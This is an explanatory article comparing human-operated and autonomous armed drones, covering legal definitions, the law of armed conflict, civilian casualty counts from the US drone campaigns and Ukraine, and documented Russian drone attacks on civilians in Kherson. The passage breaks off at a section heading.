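# Human-operated and autonomous drones: civilian harm, built-in limits and who decides to use force

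## What separates a human-operated drone from an autonomous one?

An armed drone is an aircraft with no crew on board that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. Some release a missile and fly home, while others carry an explosive charge and are destroyed on impact. The first armed drones in wide use were large aircraft flown by crews at a distant base. More recently, armed forces have also used small, cheap drones that soldiers fly near a front line. In most drone strikes a person picks the target, and many civilians have died in these strikes. Some people argue that weapons that select their own targets, within limits engineers build in, would kill fewer civilians. Opponents reply that the limits would fail in practice, or that a machine should not choose targets however well it performs.

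A human-operated drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose operator, usually watching live video, chooses the target and orders the strike. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. Several arrangements fall between the two, with software doing many of the tasks but a person still picking the target. The argument depends on where the line between the two kinds of weapon runs, and everyday talk of "AI drones" puts it in the wrong place. A truck on a country road in a war zone, of a kind both soldiers and farmers drive, can illustrate the differences.

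### One truck, five ways to strike it

In the simplest arrangement, an operator watches a truck on live video and fires at it. The operator chooses that particular truck moments before the strike, using the current picture and whatever colleagues report over the radio. The picture may be grainy or the reports wrong, but both concern that truck at that moment. The operator can call off the strike until the weapon leaves the drone.

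With terminal guidance, the operator marks a truck on the screen and software steers the drone onto it for the last few seconds. This helps when jamming breaks the radio link on the final approach. A person still chooses the truck from the same live picture, but slightly earlier than if they flew the drone all the way in. The operator may lose the chance to react, because nobody can call off the strike if a bus pulls alongside after the link has gone.

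A pre-programmed strike drone flies to fixed coordinates with no pilot steering it. A human planner, not the drone's software, chooses the location, perhaps hours or days before launch, from satellite images or an informant's report that army trucks park there. If the trucks have since left, the drone hits whatever is there now, so the danger to bystanders comes from outdated information.

A decision-support system helps people choose targets before any weapon is in the air. Software sorts through video, intercepted signals and other records and puts the truck on a list of possible targets. A person looks at the entry and approves it seconds or days before the strike, which any kind of weapon may then carry out, including a human-operated drone. Formally, that person chose the truck, but they relied on the software's summary and may not have checked the original footage.

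In the last case, a commander sends a drone to a stretch of road to strike whatever matches its target profile. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from a British disarmament group, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which such a system will apply force, such as a certain outline combined with the heat of a running engine. A truck drives into view, the sensor readings fit the profile, and the drone strikes. Someone chose the road, the hours and the profile, but nobody chose that truck. The commander knew at launch what traffic to expect on the road in general, but the only information about the truck was the sensor reading that triggered the strike.

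### Where two definitions draw the line

Many governments and campaigners share the definition of autonomous weapons given by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as weapons that select and apply force to one or more targets without human intervention. This means that a person activates the weapon, and information from its sensors (such as heat, movement, shape, weight or sound) then triggers the force on the basis of a generalised target profile. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Neil Davison, an adviser at the organisation, says it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user".

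The other definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The department has used nearly the same words since 2012, though the 2023 version dropped "human" before "operator". This changes little because, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person. The directive also has a middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which is intended to strike only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

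Applied to the truck, the two definitions give the following results.

| Arrangement | ICRC | US Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watches and fires | Not autonomous | Not autonomous; munitions that the operator guides by hand fall outside the directive |
| Operator chooses, terminal guidance finishes | Not autonomous: locking on to a pre-defined target does not count | Semi-autonomous |
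| Drone flies to fixed coordinates | Not autonomous, like other GPS-guided munitions | Semi-autonomous on a natural reading, since a person selected the target |
| Software proposes, person approves | Outside the definition, as an aid to human decisions | Semi-autonomous where it forms part of the weapon and the operator keeps the choice of target |
| Drone strikes whatever matches its profile | Autonomous | Autonomous, even if an operator can override it |

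Both definitions therefore single out the same arrangement, the drone that waits over the road with a target profile. Similar cases are harder to classify. Under the directive, a commander who orders strikes on "any truck of this model" has not selected the targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, so a weapon that an operator sends against it can be semi-autonomous, but a model of tank is only a type of target. By the same reasoning, four trucks that an officer has spotted driving in convoy are a selected group.

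Diplomats in Geneva reached the same distinction in September 2026, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). According to an unofficial automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained that a group of targets counts as specific when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined it themselves. If the system instead picks targets from within a class of objects, the weapon remains autonomous.

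Homing munitions that lock on after launch are a borderline case. An operator who has seen a truck fires the munition toward it, and the seeker switches on only when it is close. The munition hits the chosen truck if that is the only vehicle in the seeker's field of view, but if a second truck has arrived, it may hit that one instead. The US Department of Defense classes these weapons as semi-autonomous so long as crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected target. The classification can therefore depend on how people use a weapon as well as on what the weapon contains. If a crew fired the same munition at a road where they had seen nothing, it would be hard to say they were striking a selected target.

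Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since whoever lays a mine does not know who will step on it. It also counts some of the guns that shoot down missiles fired at warships. The US directive excludes mines. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this broad approach the standard view and criticises it for grouping very different machines together. The criticism has some merit, because a ship's missile defence and a drone that hunts trucks near a village raise different dangers, and a general argument for or against "autonomous weapons" can easily shift from one to the other.

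Stricter definitions also have problems. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis said it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any. The drone over the road would not have qualified. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also be able to change its own rules for doing so. Lundgren and Wood object that no such weapon could pass the legal review required of new weapons, so the definition would settle the legal debate in advance. Their objection is stronger against weapons that rewrite their own rules, which Taddeo and Blanchard mention only as a possibility. The broad definition is more useful for comparing human-operated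 and autonomous drones because it distinguishes them by whether anyone picked out the object before the weapon struck it, which is the fact that matters to the people on the road.

### Flying alone and choosing alone

A drone that flies without a pilot is not necessarily an autonomous weapon under the ICRC definition, although confusing the two is the most common mistake in the subject. A drone can take off, hold its course through jamming, recognise landmarks with a camera and reach the right field with nobody at the controls, and still strike only the truck that a person chose. Conversely, a landmine cannot move, yet it selects its victim in the sense that the definition requires.

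Outlook India (2026) describes new Ukrainian interceptor drones, which chase incoming attack drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says they carry out much of the interception on their own, but only after an operator selects the target and gives the order to engage. By that description, the interceptor relies heavily on guidance software but is not an autonomous weapon. The roles can also be reversed, so that people steer the drone to a place and software picks the target there. Investigators believe this happened in a Russian strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

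The same drone may have both modes. An operator might carry out strikes by hand in the morning, then switch the drone in the afternoon to a setting in which it attacks whatever fits its target profile. The chair of the Geneva talks said that the text agreed there classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended, so a drone with such a setting is covered even when nobody uses it. This makes evasion harder, because a maker cannot avoid the category by calling the setting secondary. It also means that classifying a drone as autonomous does not establish whether the drone or its operator selected the target in a particular strike.

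### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and journalists often classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to strike and striking. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only after a person has approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Operator control, terminal guidance, fixed coordinates and decision support would all normally count as "in the loop". The drone over the road is "on" or "out of the loop", depending on whether someone supervises it.

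Outlook India notes that these are not agreed legal classes, and US policy is not based on them either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's commentary on the 2012 version of the directive, observed that US policy neither required a human in the loop nor used the phrase. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves open how much judgment is appropriate and when.

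The same label can also cover large differences in what the person can do. An officer who watches the truck for forty minutes, sees who gets in and out, and then fires is in the loop. So is an officer who receives a list of sixty vehicles from a decision-support system and has ten seconds for each, although this officer has hardly any way of knowing when to veto a strike.

Supervision varies just as much. The directive describes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This works if the operator can see what is about to happen, has time to act, and has a working link to the weapon. The ICRC says some autonomous weapons may select and strike targets too fast for anyone to intervene. A human on the loop of such a weapon might be able to prevent the next strike but could not stop one already under way.

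Using a weapon without a human operator is not always reckless. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most existing autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles and warships, in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Almost all of these weapons have a human supervisor. A weapon that fires unsupervised at missiles over open sea could put fewer civilians at risk than a hurried officer working from a list of targets, although judging them by the loop labels alone would give the opposite ranking.

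*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum of capabilities and says that the research literature generally accepts this. How much a machine does by itself, from steering to recognising shapes, is a matter of degree. Definitions can still sort every weapon into one of two categories because they address a different question, which is whether a person chose the specific target before the drone struck it. That question usually has a yes-or-no answer. How good the person's grounds were is also a matter of degree, and it is what people argue about when they discuss meaningful human control, a standard with several competing definitions.

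People write and test an autonomous weapon's software, set its target profile and plan its mission. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an essay for military readers, argues that this earlier input cannot replace human control at the time of use. For example, an engineer who defined the outline of a truck two years ago could not have known who would be driving one today.

### What the law asks about the truck

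The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, applies to all five arrangements. The ICRC stresses that the law's duties fall on people. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they cannot hand that judgment to a machine. Three rules matter most for drones.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objects. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are also protected. A farmer's truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops to the front is a lawful target during that trip. Once the farmer is driving it home, it is a civilian object again, though its shape and engine heat are the same. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of hitting similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A tank poses less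 of a problem because it is a military object by nature and remains one.

The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. If the truck is carrying two soldiers and a few crates past a crowded market, a strike there would very probably be unlawful, while a strike on the empty road a kilometre further on might be lawful. Proportionality is judged on what the attacker could foresee, so the actual death toll, high or low, does not determine whether the attack broke the rule.

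Precautions are the steps that attackers must take, so far as feasible, to verify targets and reduce harm to civilians. They include calling off an attack when new facts show that it would be unlawful. If an operator sees soldiers get out of a targeted truck and children get in, the operator must hold fire. The duty also covers the choice of weapon. In the ICRC's view, the rules may require an attacker to use another feasible weapon instead of an autonomous one if it would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike.

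All three rules depend on facts about a particular object at a particular time, and the five arrangements differ in when a person last had those facts. An operator watching live video can check the truck until the last moment. A planner who enters coordinates has to predict what will be there when the weapon arrives. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to make such a prediction about every truck that might come down the road. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because that is when a person last makes a judgment. It concludes that the commander must be satisfied at that point that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That may be possible on an empty military road, but on a road that farmers use, it is hard to see how anyone could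 be satisfied of this without tight restrictions on what, where and when the weapon may strike.

### Borders and front lines

A cross-border strike is an attack by one state's forces on another state's territory, wherever the operator sits. An operator who hits a truck from a desk in another country carries out a cross-border strike, and so does one who has travelled with an invading army and launches the drone three kilometres from the truck. Calling a strike cross-border does not settle whether it is lawful, because the other state may have consented to it or the attacker may claim self-defence.

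An international border is also different from a front line. When one country invades another, the front separates the land the invader holds from the land the defender holds, but both sides of it still belong to the defender. If a Russian crew in occupied Ukraine sends a small drone over the front to hit a car, the drone crosses no international border, but the strike is still cross-border because Russian forces are using force on Ukrainian territory. A Ukrainian drone strike on Russian troops in the occupied area is not cross-border, because it takes place inside Ukraine, but a Ukrainian drone strike on a depot inside Russia is. Counting only the drones that fly over an international border would miss every strike that an invading army launches from ground it has taken.

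## How much harm do human-operated drones do across borders?

The two best-documented cases are the American campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which began in 2002, and the war in Ukraine. Independent groups estimate that the American strikes killed between about 400 and 1,300 civilians over nearly two decades. In Ukraine, United Nations monitors verified almost 1,600 civilian deaths from small drones between January 2024 and October 2026, most of them in Russian strikes on government-held territory. The Ukrainian figure is much more reliable because UN staff could visit many of the strike sites and talk to survivors, which hardly any outsider could do in the parts of Pakistan where American missiles landed.

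### The American campaigns

The CIA's strikes in Pakistan began in June 2004 with a missile that killed Nek Mohammed, a Taliban commander. Zenko (2014), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, averaged three independent counts and arrived at 371 strikes and 2,878 deaths, 376 of them civilian, or about one civilian death per strike. Barack Obama authorised 353 of the campaign's roughly 410 strikes, according to New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025), and nobody has documented one since mid-2018. By then the United States had stepped up its strikes in Somalia. New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018) reported that US operations there killed more people in Donald Trump's first year and a half than in the eight years of either Obama's or George W. Bush's presidency.

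Most published totals come from three groups: New America, a Washington policy institute; the Long War Journal, an American website that follows militant groups; and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom. According to *The Covert Drone Wars Archive* from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, the Bureau monitored the strikes from 2010 until 2019, when Airwars took over. New America and the Bureau have published totals for all three countries.

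| Country | Count by | Period | Strikes | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | New America | 2004–2018 | 413 | 2,366–3,702 | 245–303 |
| Pakistan | The Bureau | 2004–2020 | at least 430 | 2,515–4,026 | 424–969 |
| Yemen | New America | 2002–2020 | 374 | 1,378–1,775 | 115–149 |
| Yemen | The Bureau | 2004–2020 | at least 336 | 1,020–1,389 | 174–225 |
| Somalia | New America | 2003–2021 | 263 | 1,479–1,886 | 34–121 |
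| Somalia | The Bureau | 2004–2020 | at least 202 | 1,197–1,410 | 12–97 |

The two groups largely counted the same strikes, so adding their figures would count many people twice. The encyclopedia entry *American drone strikes in Pakistan* lists both groups' totals for Pakistan and the Long War Journal's, which is lower than either at 158 civilians.

Only the Pakistani figures consist entirely of drone strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2015) noted that the United States had used nothing else there, whereas the Bureau's totals for Yemen and Somalia also include strikes by crewed aircraft and some ground raids. The Afghan figures are even less useful for judging drones. The Bureau recorded at least 13,072 American strikes in Afghanistan and 300 to 909 civilian deaths, without separating drones from crewed aircraft. Adding Afghanistan to the other three countries gives at least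 14,040 strikes and 910 to 2,200 civilian deaths, but 93 per cent of those strikes were in Afghanistan, and the total does not show how many of the Afghan strikes were by drones.

The US government's figures are far lower. In 2016 it said that 473 counter-terrorism strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Truthout's *Obama Drone Casualty Numbers a Fraction of Those Recorded by the Bureau* compared this with the Bureau's range of 380 to 801. For 2016, the government reported 53 strikes and one civilian death. Obama had ordered officials to publish such figures every year, but Trump revoked that requirement in 2019. Congress still requires the Defense Department to report civilian deaths from its operations, but that law does not cover the CIA.

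### Why the counts disagree

By the end of 2009, estimates of civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan differed widely. New America estimated that strikes since 2006 had killed at least 500 militants and 250 civilians, which would make one in three of the dead a civilian. The Long War Journal counted 885 militants and 94 civilians, or about one civilian in ten. A US official said roughly 20 civilians had died, according to Long War Journal's *Low civilian casualties in US air campaign in Pakistan* (2009).

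Counting the deaths was difficult mainly because hardly any journalists could work in Pakistan's tribal areas, so news reports of a strike usually relied on anonymous Pakistani officials. *Counting Drone Strike Deaths* (Grut and Shah, 2012), a Columbia Law School study, found that reporters also had no common definition of a militant. The tracking groups compiled their totals from these news reports, and journalists then quoted the totals in new articles, often without the caveats. Some deaths, and probably some strikes, never reached the English-language press.

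Grut and Shah then recounted the civilian deaths in the news reports that the three groups had cited for strikes in Pakistan in 2011. They found between 72 and 155 reported deaths. The Bureau had counted 68 to 157 for the same year, the Long War Journal 30, and New America 3 to 9. New America counted people of unknown status separately, but the recount's minimum was still well over twice New America's combined count of civilians and unknowns. The news reports named 52 of the civilians, which is more civilian deaths than either New America or the Long War Journal had counted that year.

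Grut and Shah traced the differences between the groups' totals to four practices. The groups drew on different numbers of news sources. The Bureau also used material from outside the press, such as its own field research. New America and the Long War Journal did not always revise a figure when later reports changed the toll. If officials first said that all the dead were militants and a reporter later found otherwise, their totals might never include the correction. The groups also left out some of the data in the articles they listed. These practices reflected different aims, since only the Bureau consistently set out to track civilian deaths, while the others concentrated on the overall toll.

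The recount is good evidence that two of the groups missed civilian deaths that the press had credibly reported. As Grut and Shah acknowledge, it cannot establish how many people died, because it relied on the same articles and so repeats any errors in them. For Pakistan, the Bureau's range is still the best supported of the published totals, but it is wide, with an upper end more than twice the lower.

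The Bureau's civilian death toll also differs from the US government's because the two disagree over who counts as a combatant. Several Obama administration officials told the *New York Times* that the government in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, unless intelligence gathered after his death proved otherwise. If a missile killed a known fighter and two unidentified young men in a truck, this method would record no civilian deaths. Some officials defended the practice by arguing that people found near a known terrorist were probably combatants too, while a critic inside the administration called it guilt by association.

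The Director of National Intelligence, whose office published the official figures, denied in 2016 that the government treated all military-age men near a target as combatants. The office gave other reasons for the gap: outside groups could not see the secret intelligence that identified some of the dead as fighters, government analysts could use video and intercepted signals from before and after each strike, and militants planted false stories in the local press. These reasons may be true of particular strikes, but the government did not publish the intelligence behind its classifications, so outsiders cannot check whether the reasons explain a gap of several hundred deaths.

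Pakistan's government has given conflicting figures for civilian deaths, so its counts are not a reliable check on other estimates. The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People* reports that in March 2013 the government told a UN investigator that drones had killed at least 400 civilians and another 200 people who were probably non-combatants. That October, the government said that strikes since 2008 had killed 67 civilians and 2,160 militants. The first count covers a longer period, but that can explain only part of the difference. A leaked report prepared for the authorities in the tribal areas listed at least 147 civilian deaths.

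False reports can also inflate the toll. In 2011 and 2012 the Iranian broadcaster Press TV invented dozens of American drone strikes in Somalia and as many as 1,500 civilian deaths, and the Bureau's reporters exposed the fabrication. Adding up press reports would have overstated the civilian toll there more than tenfold.

### Small drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine the main source is the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission, which verifies civilian casualties case by case. *Deadly Drones*, its June 2025 bulletin, reports 395 verified deaths and 2,635 verified injuries from short-range drone attacks between the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and the end of April 2025. The mission's staff visited front-line towns, interviewed survivors and medical workers, and worked out where Russian drone crews had filmed more than a hundred videos over the Kherson region.

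The monitors define short-range drones as small remote-controlled aircraft that carry a grenade, a mortar shell or a similar charge and fly up to about 30 kilometres from their operators. Most send back live video, so the operator can pick out a single car or pedestrian. A few have no camera and follow a pre-set satellite route, so the category is close to that of human-operated drones but not identical.

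These drones caused very few casualties in 2022. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025) reported that monthly casualties doubled in July 2024 and kept rising, and that the worst month up to then was April 2025, with 42 dead and 283 injured. Some later months had fewer casualties, but the monthly average from July 2025 to October 2026 was about 480 dead and injured, compared with 325 in April 2025.

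| Period | Killed by short-range drones | Injured | Share of all civilian casualties in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 16% |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 26% |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | 30% |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 27% |
| August 2026 | 91 | 727 | 30% |
| September 2026 | 87 | 475 | 23% |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 19% |

The figures for the first ten months of 2026 come to 775 deaths and 4,729 injuries, already well above those for the whole of 2025. The annual figures come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*, a Reuters report (Farge, 2026), gave the half-year count; in the first half of 2025, 218 people were killed and 1,511 injured. Ukrainian news outlets published the mission's numbers for the following months,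 with July's in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026), August's in OBOZ.UA's *Сколько мирных людей погибло в августе из-за обстрелов РФ* (2026) and September's in UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026).

Deaths from short-range drones rose steeply between February and July 2026. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), a monthly update from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), to which the mission belongs, reported 52 deaths in February. OHCHR reported 89 in June, their highest monthly toll of the war until then, and more in July. The decline since then may not last. Casualties in the Kherson region fell in October, perhaps partly because of a temporary local ceasefire around the town of Oleshky. People near the front were still in danger that month, when deaths from glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, doubled to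 92, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026).

All these numbers are minimums because the mission counts only cases it can verify. It adds more as evidence arrives. By the time it published the August figures, its July 2026 toll from all weapons had risen from 437 deaths to 448.

Casualty counts also leave out much of the harm. *Deadly Drones* reports that some residents near the front stopped travelling by car, bread deliveries to certain villages ended after repeated attacks on the lorries, and ambulance crews came under attack at least 29 times on government-held land. The table does not count anyone who dies because an ambulance could not come. Local authorities also told the mission that drones had begun to scatter anti-personnel mines in populated areas. One such mine killed three people in a yard in the Kharkiv region in March 2025. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, so human-operated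 drones can be used to deploy autonomous weapons.

The mission excludes long-range drones from its short-range category because they fly much faster, sometimes for hundreds of kilometres, and carry larger charges. Many are pre-programmed strike drones, which nobody steers by live video. The mission's casualty figures combine long-range drones with missiles. Together, these weapons killed 682 civilians and injured 4,443 in 2025, and they caused more civilian casualties than short-range drones in every month from May to October 2026. A headline about "drone and missile attacks" in Ukraine may therefore refer mostly to weapons that no operator was watching through a camera, and readers cannot tell from the published totals how many of those casualties drones caused.

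### Occupied territory and Russia

Of the civilian casualties the mission verified up to April 2025, 89 per cent (334 deaths and 2,353 injuries) resulted from Russia's cross-border strikes on government-held land. The other 61 deaths and 282 injuries were in parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies, mostly in and around the cities of Donetsk and Horlivka, and did not result from cross-border strikes. In Horlivka in December 2024, drones hit two public buses within a few hours and injured five civilians, all of them over 60.

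The share for occupied territory is low partly because the mission has little information from there. It has no access, Ukrainian drone crews had not made their footage public when it prepared the bulletin, and public information has since become scarcer. For September 2026 it verified 18 deaths and 44 injuries in occupied areas from all weapons, but Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026) reported that the real figure was probably much higher. For October the mission had confirmed 12 deaths and 18 injuries, while statements by Russian authorities about individual incidents added up to at least 90 deaths and 306 injuries.

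The only casualty figures for Russia itself come from the Russian authorities. They reported that Ukrainian attacks killed 253 civilians and injured 1,872 in 2025, then killed 250 and injured 1,596 in the first half of 2026 alone (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026*, 2026). For July they reported 79 killed and 601 injured (UN News, *Ukraine*, 2026). The UN mission could not verify these numbers, though that does not mean the deaths did not happen. The Russian authorities have also not consistently separated casualties by weapon, so it is unclear how many were due to drones, let alone human-operated ones. Both governments deny targeting civilians.

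### Other states

Armed drones have spread far beyond these cases. In its May 2026 note *Civilian Protection in 2026*, the Global Protection Cluster, a network of humanitarian agencies, listed them among the most pressing dangers to civilians in the crises where its members work. Reliable counts for particular states are much harder to find.

The harm done by cross-border drone strikes is hard to measure in Libya. New America recorded about 4,500 air, drone and artillery strikes there between the end of the 2011 international intervention and March 2020. Those responsible included Libyan factions and the governments of Egypt, Russia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The United States carried out 550 of the strikes, which killed between 11 and 21 civilians. But New America's total combines drone strikes with those by jets and artillery, and when several air forces support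 rival sides in a war, investigators may be unable to tell which one fired.

Pakistan, where American drones once struck, now operates its own armed drones. A cross-border count would include any Pakistani drone strike in Afghanistan, but not the campaign that the *New York Times* described in June 2025, which takes place inside Pakistan.

### Are drones worse than jets or artillery?

A weapon's casualty total depends on how often armed forces use it as well as on how dangerous each use is. In June 2026 OHCHR recorded 677 civilian casualties from short-range drones, 324 from aerial bombs, and 198 from artillery and rocket launchers. If crews launched a hundred small drones for every bomb dropped, each drone launch was far less dangerous to civilians than each bomb, even though drones caused more casualties in total. About 13 or 14 per cent of the casualties in each group died, so counting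 only deaths would give much the same comparison.

A proper comparison of the weapons would require knowing how many strikes harmed no civilians. *Deadly Drones* lists at least 237 attacks on cars and buses on government-held land that killed or injured civilians, with 99 deaths and 469 injuries in total. That is a little over two casualties per attack, but the average leaves out attacks that harmed no civilians. The number of drones bought can't replace the missing figure. Ukraine's defence ministry reported buying 1.5 million small video-guided drones in 2024, but many drones never reach a target and others hit soldiers. Ukraine's purchases also exclude the Russian drones that caused most of the verified civilian casualties.

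The bulletin's one useful comparison between weapons concerns who gets hurt. About two-thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones were men, while for other weapons in the Kherson region the share was generally 50 to 55 per cent. The mission suggests that operators may be assuming, without checking, that men are soldiers. Another possible reason is that drone crews hunt vehicles and people outdoors, while shells and bombs hit homes, and men near the front may spend more time on the roads. Either way, a camera changes which civilians are in danger, but the comparison doesn't show whether drones harm more or fewer civilians per strike.

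The number of strikes in the American campaigns is roughly known, which allows a cruder comparison of deaths per strike. An opinion article on Common Dreams (2016), a US news site, used official figures for 2009 to 2015 to calculate that about one non-combatant had died for every seven strikes. UN data for Afghanistan in 2014 gave one civilian death for every 11 international airstrikes. The article concluded that the CIA's and special forces' drones were significantly more likely to kill civilians than conventional American airstrikes.

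The size of the difference depends almost entirely on whose count one accepts. The government's lowest figure, 64 civilian deaths, gives one death per seven strikes, and its highest, 116, gives about one per four. On that range, a drone strike was between one and a half and nearly three times as deadly to civilians as an airstrike in Afghanistan. Dividing the Bureau's range by the same 473 strikes makes it between nine and nineteen times as deadly. Drone strikes were deadlier to civilians on every count, which lends that conclusion some weight.

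Still, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the aircraft. It sets seven years of strikes in several countries against one year in Afghanistan, and the Afghan figure covers all international airstrikes, some of which may have come from drones. Foreign troops on the ground in Afghanistan could also report what they saw near a target, whereas in Pakistan's tribal areas the CIA often had to rely on video and informants. If a jet had bombed one of the same houses based on the same information, the people inside would have been no safer, and a larger bomb might have killed the neighbours as well.

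The rate of civilian deaths from American strikes also varies widely, even when the type of aircraft is roughly the same. New America's totals give about six or seven civilian deaths for every ten strikes in Pakistan and three or four for every ten in Yemen, although some of the Yemen strikes did not involve drones. The US government's figures fell from one civilian death for every four to seven strikes in 2009–2015 to one for every 53 in 2016. Part of that drop may come from how officials classified the dead. Even so, these differences suggest that the choice of targets and the rules for approving a strike matter at least as much as whether a pilot sits in the aircraft.

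Crawford, writing for the Costs of War project at Brown University, points out that drones were not the largest source of civilian deaths in Pakistan's war. Militants killed thousands of people in bombings, assassinations and ambushes, and the Pakistani army killed others with mortars and bombs. Whether American drones added to that toll or took the place of something worse depends on what would have happened without them, which strike counts and casualty lists cannot show.

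## Why do civilians die when a person is in control?

A person chose the target in almost all the strikes behind the casualty figures for Pakistan and the Ukrainian front, but the civilians died for different reasons. Some operators set out to kill them. Other crews mistook a civilian for a fighter, or worked under rules that let them fire at people they could not name. Elsewhere, officers approved a target from records that were years out of date. These reasons matter to the case for autonomous weapons because built-in limits on what, where or when a weapon strikes would prevent only some of these deaths. Such limits might stop a crew from making a mistake but not from attacking civilians on purpose.

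### Deliberate attacks in Kherson

Kherson is a city in southern Ukraine, on the right bank of the Dnipro river. Russian troops captured it early in the 2022 invasion and withdrew to the left bank that November, and the two armies have fought across the river since. In July 2024 Russian drone crews began systematically attacking civilians on the Ukrainian side, according to *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine. The commission, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, found such attacks in Kherson and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the river.

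The crews mostly flew ordinary camera drones that they had altered to drop explosives and return for more. In September 2024 a 23-year-old woman was cycling into the city from Antonivka, a nearby settlement, when she noticed a drone following her. She tried to get away, but it dropped an explosive near her, injuring her leg. A Russian Telegram channel then posted the video with a caption boasting of the hit. Other operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping explosives. In the village of Veletenske, a drone disabled an ambulance that had come for a woman wounded by shelling. When a second ambulance arrived, another drone set it on fire and the driver burned to death.

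The commission interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos and matched 124 of the videos to a location. It also traced and spoke to some of the people in the footage. The videos are the best evidence of intent because they came from the drones' own cameras and show roughly what the operator saw. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the scene of the incidents it investigated. The people running the Telegram channels published a map of a "red zone" of about 45 square kilometres and wrote that any movement inside it was a target. One channel had more than 50,000 followers and was registered with the Russian authorities.

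On this evidence, the commission concluded that the individual attacks were war crimes because the operators intentionally attacked civilians. It found that publishing footage of the victims was a separate war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. It also found that the attacks' main purpose was to spread terror among the population, which the law of armed conflict forbids. The commission judged the attacks to be part of a coordinated state policy, and therefore murder as a crime against humanity, because they were widespread, followed a regular method and needed a steady supply of crews and equipment.

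In May 2025 the commission said that Russian forces "may have" also committed the crime of forcible transfer, which means driving people out of the area where they live. By October it had concluded that they had. UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025) reported that the commission had by then documented attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the right bank, in three regions, after carrying out 226 interviews and locating 247 videos.

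Russia does not recognise the commission and did not answer its questions about the drone attacks. Russian authorities accuse Ukrainian crews of attacking civilians in the occupied part of the region. The commission looked into these claims but has reached no conclusion because it had neither access to the territory nor Russia's cooperation.

The evidence of intent in the located videos is hard to dispute. The commission cites no written order, so the existence of a state policy is an inference, but a reasonable one. A few rogue crews could hardly have kept up these attacks for ten months while a registered channel showed them almost daily. The videos cannot show how often operators in the area saw a civilian and held their fire, because the channels had no reason to post such footage.

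The operator could already see the cyclist, so a better camera would not have saved her. A built-in limit would not have helped much either, because these crews had already converted civilian drones into weapons and could have removed the limit or bought a drone without one. Commanders who wanted the attacks to stop could have forbidden them and punished anyone who disobeyed.

### The wrong white Toyota

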